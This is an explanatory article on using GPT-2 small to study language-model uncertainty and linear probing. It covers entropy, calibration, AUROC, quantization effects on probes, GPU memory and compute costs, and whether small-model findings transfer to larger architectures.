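# What uncertainty and probing experiments on GPT-2-sized language models show about larger models

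## GPT-2 small, probes and measures of uncertainty

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019. It has about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Given some English text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It is tiny and weak by the standards of 2026, but it is free, well documented and small enough to run in a web browser, so researchers still use it to study what happens inside language models, especially how they handle uncertainty. Hardly anyone cares about GPT-2 small for its own sake. The models people rely on are far larger, and only experiments can show which findings carry over to them.

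### One model, two names

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes and published the smallest first. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that the company held back the larger models because it feared misuse, such as fake news and automated abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May 2019, the 774-million version in August, and the full model of about 1.5 billion parameters nine months after the first release. The four models share one design but differ in depth and width. The smallest has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers, while the largest has 48 layers and uses 1,600.

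The smallest GPT-2 model is labeled both 117M and 124M. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), which introduced the GPT-2 family, gave its size as 117 million parameters. OpenAI later added a note to its code saying that the original counts "were wrong due to an error". The exact figure is 124,439,808, according to the web calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) still lists the model as 117M.

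OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but left out Wikipedia. GPT-2 is a base model, trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-2*, repeats OpenAI's warning that models of this kind do not distinguish fact from fiction. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage from its wider context, Radford and colleagues measured 46% accuracy for the smallest model and 63% for the largest. Both models are far less capable than current systems in almost every respect.

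The model is still heavily used. Hugging Face counted about 10 million downloads in one month of 2026. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied it alongside five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares it to the white mice of biology and says that, because its architecture is representative, experiments that work on it transfer easily to most large models. That claim is too strong, because a shared architecture lets researchers run the same experiment on a larger model but doesn't guarantee the same result. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) is more careful, and follows its main runs on GPT-2 small with checks on three larger models.

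### From text to next-token probabilities

A fixed procedure first splits GPT-2's input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows with a live copy of the model that the unfinished sentence "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens: "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers". The model can take in at most 1,024 tokens at once.

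Each token has its own row of 768 numbers in a table called the token embeddings. The model looks up that row and adds a second list of 768 numbers that encodes the token's position. The sum is the token's initial hidden state, the list of numbers that every layer then updates. Each component of a layer computes a result from the current list and adds it back. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

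Each of the 12 layers makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. A layer has 12 attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. To update "powers", a head compares its query only with the keys of that token and the tokens before it, then mixes their values, giving most weight to the closest matches. The last token can therefore receive information from the " em" before it, which distinguishes "empowers" from the word "powers".

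The second addition comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token separately. In GPT-2 small, each layer's MLP has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 768 incoming numbers and applies a fixed nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies its own fixed list of 768 output weights by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream. After 12 layers, the hidden state at "powers" is the sum of the original embedding, the position vector and 24 additions.

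Before each of these components reads the stream, and once more at the very end, the model applies layer normalisation (LayerNorm). For a hidden state x the operation is

LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε) × γ + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are lists of learned numbers. In words, LayerNorm centres the 768 numbers on zero, brings them to a standard spread, and then stretches and shifts each one by a learned amount.

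The last step turns the normalised hidden state at "powers" into a prediction. A matrix known as the unembedding maps its 768 numbers to 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. (GPT-2 reuses the token embedding table for this, so the step costs no extra parameters.) These raw scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

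probability of token i = e^(logit i) / sum of e^(logit j) over all tokens j

For three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Halving all three logits gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The order is the same, but the model is much less confident in the most likely token. So a component that scales all the logits up or down together can change the model's confidence without changing its prediction.

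### Entropy and calibration

The usual summary of how spread out such a distribution is goes by the name of predictive entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … )

with one term for each token in the vocabulary. Take two invented distributions over just four tokens. In the confident one the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the entropy comes to 0.17. In the spread-out one they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 1.28. The unit is the nat, which belongs to the natural logarithm. Raising e to the entropy gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally likely options that would be just as uncertain: about 1.2 for the confident distribution and 3.6 for the other. For GPT-2's full vocabulary the entropy can range from 0 to about 10.8 nats.

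Entropy is computed from the model's output alone, while calibration compares the model's probabilities with the text that actually comes next. Suppose a model gives some token a probability of 70% on 1,000 occasions. If that token comes next about 700 times, the model is calibrated at that level; if it comes next only 500 times, the model is overconfident. Good calibration does not make a model useful, however. A model that ignored its input and always gave each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in English would be perfectly calibrated.

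### Linear probes

Researchers can measure entropy and calibration from the model's output alone, but a linear probe uses its hidden states. The probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those states while the model's weights stay fixed.

Take truth as the property. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, use pairs of statements such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", which is true, and the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps", which is false. To probe GPT-2 small with such pairs, a researcher would run every sentence through the model, save the 768 numbers at the last token after some chosen layer, and label each saved list 1 for true or 0 for false. If x is one of these lists, the probe computes

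probability of "true" = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of 768 weights, and w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching number in x. The offset b is a single number, and the sigmoid converts w·x + b to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. This is logistic regression with 769 numbers to learn.

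A still simpler version, called a difference-of-means or mass-mean probe, needs no training loop. Li and Kim use it to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They centre the hidden states on zero, average those of each class, and use the difference between the two averages as w, with no offset. For example, if hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 0.5) for grammatical sentences and (−1, −0.5) for ungrammatical ones, w would be (2, 1). A new sentence at (0.5, −0.4) would then score 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.6. Since sigmoid(0.6) is about 0.65, the probe would class it as grammatical.

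Researchers use linear probes because a powerful classifier could learn the task itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes linear probes as simple enough to read what a state encodes rather than learn the task. A probe with 768 weights can still fit a lot of noise, so researchers test probes on held-out examples and compare them with a baseline that should fail. Li and Kim fit a second set of probes to shuffled labels, and count a probe as successful only if it beats those by a statistically significant margin of at least 5%. Probing can take very few resources. For a university course, Riemenschneider (2024), in *GPT-2 small*, used 1,000 English sentences and trained logistic regressions to identify grammatical subjects from the model's hidden states at every layer,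 also comparing them with a random baseline.

Accuracy is a poor way to score a probe when one class is rare. In the chain-of-thought study, only 17% of one model's cases were positive on average, so a probe that always answered no would have been right 83% of the time. Researchers therefore tend to report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six true-false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

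The AUROC does not depend on how common each class is, but *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) warns that it is misleading when researchers keep only the cases above some confidence cut-off. It also does not measure calibration. Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the scores inaccurate as probabilities.

### Reading a property out is not the same as using it

A high AUROC shows that the property can be read out of the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. For example, a hidden state may contain leftover information from earlier processing that no later component reads (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the shortcomings of probing.

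The standard causal check is ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero or with its average and measuring the effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) ablate single neurons in GPT-2 small in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. If a neuron's activation on some token is 3.0 and its average over a large body of text is 0.5, they subtract 2.5 times the neuron's output weights from the hidden state, run the rest of the model, and measure the change in loss (the penalty for a poor prediction). If the loss barely changes, either the model did not depend on that neuron at that token or something else compensated.

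*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) applied this kind of test to a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a model about 70 times the size of GPT-2 small. The researchers split the hidden states into a large set of separate features and ablated different groups of them. Ablating features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. So part of what the probe used had little effect on the model's behaviour, and the researchers argue that the probe's weights alone could not show which part.

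Ablating the single direction that a probe found may leave a property in place, because the property can lie along several directions in the hidden state. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore argues that removing one direction cannot show whether the model needs the property. An ablation can also do damage unrelated to the question being studied, so good studies include controls. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct physics problems containing an irrelevant detail, and on many of them changing that detail lowered the probability of the correct answer. Knocking out four attention heads removed about 97% of the drop on a panel of 20 problems (with the repair on each problem capped at 100%). Random disturbances of the same size removed 2%, which makes it hard to attribute the result to general damage.

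### Three questions that share one word

"Uncertainty" can refer to how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, which predictive entropy measures. It can also refer to how much the model does not know. More data or a larger model could remove this epistemic uncertainty, but not the aleatoric uncertainty that remains because the text itself could continue in several ways. Finally, it can refer to whether a particular answer is right.

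High entropy, wrong answers and gaps in knowledge don't always occur together. After "My favourite colour is", even an ideal model should spread its probability over a dozen colours, so the entropy is high although there is nothing left to learn. After "The capital of Australia is", a weak model might put 95% on Sydney, so the entropy is low although the answer is wrong and the model lacks the relevant knowledge. One of the problems in Mishra and colleagues' set asks for the kinetic energy of an object and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. The model gave the right answer, 36 joules, for all four floor areas tested, but the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats between the smallest area and the largest, which means the probability fell by a factor of almost three.

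Entropy takes no extra computation, but it can be a weak predictor of the part of a model's loss that a better model could remove. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that, for the largest Qwen models in the study, entropy accounted for about a tenth of the variation in this part of the loss from one context to another. Disagreement among several separately trained models accounted for more than half.

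## What fits in a small GPU's memory, and why researchers choose 124 million parameters

To measure disagreement among separately trained models, someone has to train them, while entropy and linear probes need only one finished model. This matters a lot on a modest graphics card (GPU), because training a model takes many times more memory than running it. Limited memory forces researchers with such a card to use GPT-2 small for some experiments, but usually not for probing.

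### Weights and training

The memory a model's weights need is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, a 16-bit number 2 bytes and a 4-bit number half a byte. Training with Adam, the usual optimizer, takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient (which the optimizer uses to update the weight) and 8 for two running averages. Mixed-precision training, which does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, divides these bytes differently but needs about the same total.

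| Parameters | 32-bit weights | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights | Full training with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.5 GB | 0.25 GB | 0.06 GB | 2 GB |
| 1 billion | 4 GB | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | 16 GB |
| 7 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | 112 GB |
| 70 billion | 280 GB | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1,120 GB |

Most consumer cards have between 8 and 24 GB of memory. A 24 GB card has just enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters, but even an 80 GB data-centre card has too little to train one with 7 billion.

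The 4-bit column is slightly optimistic, because quantization (storing weights in fewer bits) needs some extra numbers and usually leaves parts of the model in 16-bit. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, loaded three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 4-bit, and the weights took 4.5 to 5.5 GB each. The largest, Llama-3.1-8B, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its embedding and unembedding tables alone take 2.1 GB in 16-bit.

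### Costs that are easy to miss

GPT-2 small computes 50,257 logits at every token. For 8 sequences of 1,024 tokens, storing them in 32-bit takes

8 × 1,024 × 50,257 × 4 bytes = 1.65 GB

which is more than three times the size of the model's weights. Training needs a gradient of the same size on top. A probing study can skip the logits altogether, since the hidden states come before the unembedding. A study of entropy can't, but it can process a few hundred tokens at a time and save only one entropy value for each.

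Attention weights can also take up a lot of memory. Each head computes one weight for every pair of tokens, and researchers who study heads often save them all. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads and a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, that takes 0.6 GB in 32-bit precision. The memory needed grows with the square of the sequence length, so prompts of a few dozen tokens need very little.

Saved hidden states also take up a lot of space. In 16-bit precision, one layer's states for a million tokens take 1.5 GB at GPT-2 small's width of 768, 8.2 GB at Llama-3.1-8B's width of 4,096, and 16.4 GB at the 70B Llama models' width of 8,192. Saving all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would take 262 GB, and all 80 layers of a 70B model 1.3 TB. These files can be stored on disk instead of the GPU, but they are still a burden for studies that label every token, as many studies of next-token uncertainty do. Truth probes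 avoid the problem because they need only one token per statement. Aiersilan used 400 items per dataset, so the states from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B would take only about 0.1 GB per dataset.

### Probing a 7B model on a small card

Probing needs only forward passes (running the model without training it), so the GPU can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. The weights therefore take up most of the memory used.

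Aiersilan ran the whole study in about 4 to 8 hours on one RTX 5060, a consumer card with 8 GB of memory. Linear probes separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000, depending on the model and dataset. Most of the running time went to the comparison methods that sample several answers per question, so the probes alone would have taken less time.

A 24 GB card can run an 8B model without quantization. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, extracted hidden states from two 8B models in 16-bit on a single 24 GB L4 GPU through Google Colab. Only the 32-bit runs, with 32 GB of weights per model, needed a larger GPU.

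A 70B model in 4-bit won't fit on a 24 GB card, but *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) ran several such models on one A6000, a 48 GB workstation card. The hardware listed in a paper can exceed what the experiment needs. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) used two 80 GB GPUs for every model of 7 billion parameters or more, although the 16-bit weights of the largest, Pythia-12B, take only 24 GB.

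Some software only simulates quantization, which saves no memory. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, rounded the weights to values that 4 bits can represent but still stored them in 16-bit. They therefore had to leave out a 4B model, because its weights took 8 GB and they had only 6 GB free. Real 4-bit storage would have needed only about 2 GB.

### What quantization does to probes

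The simplest form of quantization is rounding. Khan and colleagues split the weights into groups of 64 and give each group its own scale, which for 4 bits is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7. If the largest weight is 0.14, the scale is 0.02, and each weight in the group is rounded to a multiple of 0.02. A weight of 0.053 becomes 0.06, and a weight of 0.008 becomes 0. In the smaller of their two models, 16% of the weights rounded to zero. More elaborate methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to reduce the damage.

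Probes still work well after a model is quantized. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on a 2B and a 7B model in 16-bit, then applied the frozen probes to altered versions of the same models. The median AUROC loss was between 0.002 and 0.006 across the quantization methods. Only 1.9% of quantized cases lost 0.05 or more, compared with 43% to 54% after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast. Reusing a probe after quantization is a harder test than most probing studies need to pass, because researchers studying a quantized model normally train the probe on that model's own hidden states.

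Fu and colleagues did train probes on each version separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy of probes for true and false statements changed similarly across layers in the original and a 4-bit version, rising through the early layers and then levelling off near 100%. The models' answers also mostly stayed accurate, but one 4-bit method cut Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on statements joined by "and" from 92% to 74%, while another left it at 93%. At 2 bits, accuracy could drop much further. In one 2-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 97% to 68% on simple statements and from 93% to 49% on negated ones.

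Aiersilan's high scores show that probes can work very well on 4-bit models. The study has no 16-bit runs for comparison, however, so it doesn't show whether quantization lowered those scores.

However, researchers should not mix precisions within one dataset. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) trained a linear classifier to tell whether a hidden state came from the 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit version of a model. Guessing would be right a third of the time, but after the first quantized layer the classifier was right almost every time. If the true statements in a dataset came mostly from a 16-bit run and the false ones from a 4-bit run, a probe could score perfectly without learning anything about truth.

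The choice between 32-bit and 16-bit precision matters much less, at least when the model is only processing a fixed text. In Khatri's experiments, changing the precision or the batch size never moved a probe's accuracy at the end of the prompt by more than 0.47 percentage points. But when the model generated text in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size meant that the output had diverged by the twentieth token in 25% of cases, and a probe is then applied to a different text. Another 16-bit format, float16, can't represent numbers above 65,504. The hidden states of Gemma-3-4B exceed that limit, so every result from its later layers was invalid.

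### What quantization does to confidence

Calibration is more fragile than probe accuracy because it depends on the exact probabilities, not only their order. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of five models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters. Most changes in confidence and calibration were small, and calibration improved about as often as it worsened. Exceptions included a 13% drop in Llama-2-7B's average confidence on a toxicity dataset.

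Smaller models seem to lose more accuracy when quantized. Khan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 14 points and the larger one's by 6, while at 6 bits neither model lost any accuracy. At 4 bits the smaller model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.33, but averaging its probabilities over four orderings of the answer options reduced this to 0.09. The study used the crudest kind of quantization, and better methods do less harm at 4 bits, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a 0.6B model can be quantized as far as a 7B model without losing more accuracy. GPT-2 small doesn't need to be quantized, since even its 32-bit weights fit on almost any GPU.

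The choice of measure also matters. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions at about 5 bits and at 16 bits. The four subjects kept the same order at both precisions when ranked by AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Arts was highest and science lowest. But when they were ranked by M-ratio, which adjusts this separation for how hard the questions are, arts was last at 5 bits and first at 16. Four subjects are too few to prove that AUROC rankings are always stable, but the change in the M-ratio ranking is a good reason not to compare M-ratios across precisions.

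Other effects of quantization may not show up in average accuracy or calibration. *Compress and Forget* (2026) tested how well three models keep track of values that change repeatedly. Quantizing to 4 bits made all three more likely to confuse an up-to-date value with similar, outdated ones. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing the sample text that guides quantization, across 8 models and 9 benchmarks. No single choice best preserved every kind of uncertainty. The one that best preserved which questions a model treats as unanswerable was not the best for ordinary multiple-choice questions.

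Recalibration can repair some of this. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies a system that answers only when its uncertainty score is low enough. After the researchers reset the cut-off for each precision, the error rate stayed below their 10% target at 16, 8 and 4 bits, though a 4-bit model sometimes answered fewer questions.

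A quantized 7B model is therefore a reasonable choice for testing whether a probe works or which of two scores ranks answers better. Researchers making claims about the model's exact level of confidence should repeat at least a sample of the measurements in 16-bit, on a rented GPU if necessary.

### Where a small model is decisive

Quantization lets a researcher fine-tune a 7B model on a small GPU, but it doesn't make training one from scratch feasible. The original weights are stored in 4 bits and left unchanged while the researcher trains small added matrices. Several models fine-tuned this way from the same original are not independent training runs, because they share what the original learned and failed to learn. Measuring how much a result depends on the random seed, or building a true ensemble, requires training every model from scratch or finding separately trained copies that someone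 else has made.

Even if memory were no obstacle, time would be. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For GPT-2 small and 10 billion tokens, that is

6 × 124 million × 10 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

A card that sustains 60 trillion operations per second, which is plausible for a high-end consumer GPU running efficient code, would train a 124M model on 10 billion tokens in about 34 hours. Ten seeds would take two weeks. A 7B model would take 81 days per seed on the same text, and that is far too little text to train it well.

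Rented hardware is much faster. In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a 124M GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens in about 90 minutes, using eight A100 GPUs at a cost of about $20. By 2025, participants in a public speed contest that grew out of this work had reached the same loss in under three minutes on eight newer H100s, which costs about a dollar at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour. They did it partly by changing the model's design and its optimizer, so tools made for GPT-2 may not work on the resulting model. Training a true copy of GPT-2 small would cost closer to what Karpathy spent.

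Model size also limits the use of gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each component contributed to a prediction. It needs a backward pass through the model, so the GPU must keep intermediate results that a forward pass alone could discard. Singh and Sajjad used integrated gradients, a version that repeats the calculation at many points for each input. On models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, it needed so much computation that they ran it on only one of their five datasets, and they examined only the first, middle and last layers.

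The computation needed to ablate every component in turn grows quickly with model size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, so a full sweep takes 156 forward passes per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs, so a sweep takes 1,056 passes, and each pass takes about 65 times as much arithmetic. The full sweep therefore takes about 440 times as much arithmetic, and the ratio is even larger when testing pairs of components.

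The same factor of 65 applies to ordinary reruns. If a probing experiment takes an hour on GPT-2 small, the equivalent on an 8B model could take almost three days on the same card. Most experiments contain mistakes the first time, so a researcher who can fix a bug and get new results the same morning will get much further. The small model also makes it practical to run everything in 32-bit, where Khatri found that changing the batch size changed no probe verdicts in 201,960 evaluations.

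### Tools and known answers

Another advantage of GPT-2 small is that it is already well studied. Stanford researchers have released five versions trained from different random seeds, which can differ internally even where their behaviour matches. Researchers have also published several circuits, each a small set of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. Newcomers can check a new method against these.

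Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, for example, tests a cross-layer transcoder, a tool that approximates a model's MLPs with a large set of features that are easier to interpret. The company, which studies the internals of AI models, chose GPT-2 small because researchers had already worked out much of how it completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The tool found features that promote larger numbers, but some of them promoted the same years whatever the starting year was, unlike the neurons identified in the earlier work. Researchers could notice this discrepancy only because they had the earlier circuit for comparison.

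Such tools can be far larger than the model they are used to explain. Goodfire's tool has 49,152 features in each of 12 layers, and each feature has separate output weights for its own layer and every later one. In total it has about 3.4 billion weights, about 27 times as many as GPT-2 small. Training them with Adam, at 16 bytes per weight, would take 54 GB of memory. So even with the smallest GPT-2, a researcher with a small GPU may have to download a tool instead of training one.

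The most common tool of this kind is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks each hidden state down into a few active features from a long learned list. Ready-made ones exist for GPT-2 small, but now also for larger models. Tamoyan and colleagues used a published set that covers every layer of Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, and note that training new ones takes a great deal of data. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used both new and ready-made autoencoders to study how typos affect a model's internals. They first trained a GPT-2-style model of 25 million parameters on children's stories without typos, along with an autoencoder for each of its 8 layers. Because they controlled the training data, they knew the model had never seen a typo. They then checked whether the effect appeared in a realistic setting, using Llama-3.1-8B and an autoencoder that Goodfire had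 already trained.

### What hardware academics have

Many academics have more than one small GPU. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 and found that a typical respondent could use 4 GPUs for days at a time. Most used their institution's machines, and very few rented cloud computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still relies on a 2024 survey for data on academic access, and reports that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The April survey spread through word of mouth, Twitter and university Slack channels, so it may not represent researchers at poorer institutions.

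The kind of GPU matters as much as the number. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, says that individual labs use lower-end cards such as the 2080, the 4090 and the V100, along with a few A6000s or A100s that lab members share. Four 4090s have 96 GB of memory in total, which is more than enough for a 70B model in 4-bit but not enough for full training of a 7B model.

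Researchers disagree about how much this holds them back. In a survey of more than 400 AI researchers by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, respondents named talent more often than computing power as the limit on their choice of projects. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later study, reviewed 6,517 papers and found that those using more computing power tended to receive more citations. This correlation doesn't show that computing power caused the additional citations, since well-funded groups have other advantages too.

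### Using someone else's GPU

Researchers can also study large models without owning the hardware. The simplest way is to rent a GPU by the hour, as Khatri did. Another is to use a shared service such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project that hosts large open models. A researcher writes code on a laptop with the NNsight library, for example to read the hidden states at layer 40 or set an attention head's output to zero. The service runs the code on its own machines and sends back the results.

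This lets researchers study models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, but only those that the service hosts at the time. Users share the machines, so they may have to wait, and a project can stall if the service withdraws a model halfway through. For a 70B model, one layer's activations for a million tokens take up 16.4 GB, so it is better to compute averages or probe scores on the server and download only those. The service also doesn't help researchers who need to train ten models from scratch.

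Commercial interfaces to closed models are much more limited. Suresh and colleagues could measure how typos lowered the accuracy of two OpenAI models, but they had no access to the models' weights or hidden states, so they couldn't check whether the internal effect they had found in Llama also occurred in those models.

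## What it means for a small-model result to transfer

The drop in accuracy in the typo study by Suresh and colleagues transfers to OpenAI's closed models, but nobody outside the company can check whether the internal effect does too.

### Five different claims

Saying that a small-model result transfers can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the phenomenon also exists in larger models. A stronger claim is that the same mechanism produces it there. A third is that the effect is equally large in bigger models or changes predictably with size. A fourth is that the method that works best in the small model also works best in larger ones. A fifth is that a tool built in one model, such as a probe, can be reused in another.

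As an invented example, suppose a researcher wants to flag wrong answers to trivia questions. In GPT-2 small, predictive entropy does this with an AUROC of 0.60, and a linear probe reaches 0.68. In a model with 7 billion parameters, entropy reaches 0.82 and a newly trained probe reaches 0.78. Both methods beat guessing in both models, so that result transfers. But the ranking reverses, so anyone who chose the probe for the larger model because of the GPT-2 result would have picked the worse method. The effect sizes also differ. The scores don't show whether the two models compute the signal in the same way.

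"The same mechanism" can mean several things. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways components of two models can correspond. They may do the same job, emerge at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to the same kinds of components, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. Trott treats doing the same job as the minimum and the others as additional evidence.

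Trott compared when and where attention heads that attend to the previous token emerge in Pythia models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged at about the same time in every model, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. Their positions varied much more, even between seeds of the same size. So a researcher who finds such a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small should expect other models to have one, but not necessarily in the same layer. The study measured only which tokens the heads attended to, not what the heads contributed to predictions.

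### The laboratory-animal argument

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, the paper that calls GPT-2 small a white mouse, compares experiments on it to testing vaccines on mice. To reach the conclusion that findings carry over, the argument needs three premises:

1. GPT-2 small has the same architecture as larger language models.
2. It has the same training objective, which is to predict the next token.
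3. Larger models are more capable, but the difference is only one of degree.

Therefore, the argument goes, what researchers find in GPT-2 small also holds in larger models.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Two models that differ only in their random seed satisfy the premises perfectly, yet the attention heads Trott studied appeared in different layers depending on the seed. The premises still seem to be reasons to expect transfer, just as results in mice are a sensible place to start even though they often fail in people. Those reasons may be strong for one kind of claim and weak for another.

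### Is the architecture the same?

GPT-2 and current open models are all transformers, but developers have replaced many of GPT-2's parts. Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* goes through the changes one by one, up to the open models OpenAI released in 2025. The table below adds a few differences in training and the kinds of result each difference could plausibly affect.

| | GPT-2 small | Many current open models | Results it could affect |
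|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Learned vector added to the hidden state | Rotary: queries and keys rotate according to position | Probes for position and word order |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean | Neurons that adjust confidence |
| Embedding and unembedding | One shared ("tied") table | Often two separate tables | Comparisons of token embeddings |
| Dropout in training | 10% | Usually none | Ablation and editing |
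| MLPs | One per layer | Gated, and sometimes a mixture of experts | Studies of single neurons |
| Attention | Separate keys and values for every head | Groups of heads share keys and values | Studies of single heads |
| Context | 1,024 tokens | Often 100,000 or more | Anything involving long texts |
| Later training | None | Instruction training, often reasoning training | Refusal, stated confidence, self-checking |

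Token position is the clearest example of a probing result that depends on architecture. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the initial hidden state, so a probe can read a token's position before the first layer. A rotary model's initial hidden state contains only the token's embedding, so the same probe would find no position information there.

Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm is a subtler change. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so adding the same amount to all 768 numbers in its input doesn't change its output. The same addition does change the output of RMSNorm, which rescales without subtracting the mean. This could matter for neurons that affect the model's confidence through the final normalisation, like some of those that Stolfo and colleagues ablated.

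In a mixture of experts, each layer has many MLPs and runs only a few of them for each token. The smaller gpt-oss model has 32 per layer and uses 4. A neuron in an unused MLP has no activation on that token, so replacing its activation with an average no longer has an obvious meaning.

Dropout sets a random share of a model's activations to zero at each training step. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) found that Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters predicted text better when trained without it. In a separate test on BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words, facts were easier to change when the model was trained without dropout, though only with one of two editing methods. The researchers suggest that dropout leads a model to store several copies of a fact. If they are right, ablating one component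 of GPT-2, which was trained with dropout, may do less damage than the same ablation in a newer model trained without it, because other copies remain. They did not test ablation, so this is only a reason for caution when applying GPT-2 ablation results to newer models.

Whether a model has tied embeddings also affects which embedding table a researcher should compare. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, measured the similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens in the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Tokens that were close together in one GPT-2 model tended to be close in the others. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input embedding and unembedding tables, the similarities matched those of other Llama models only in the unembedding table.

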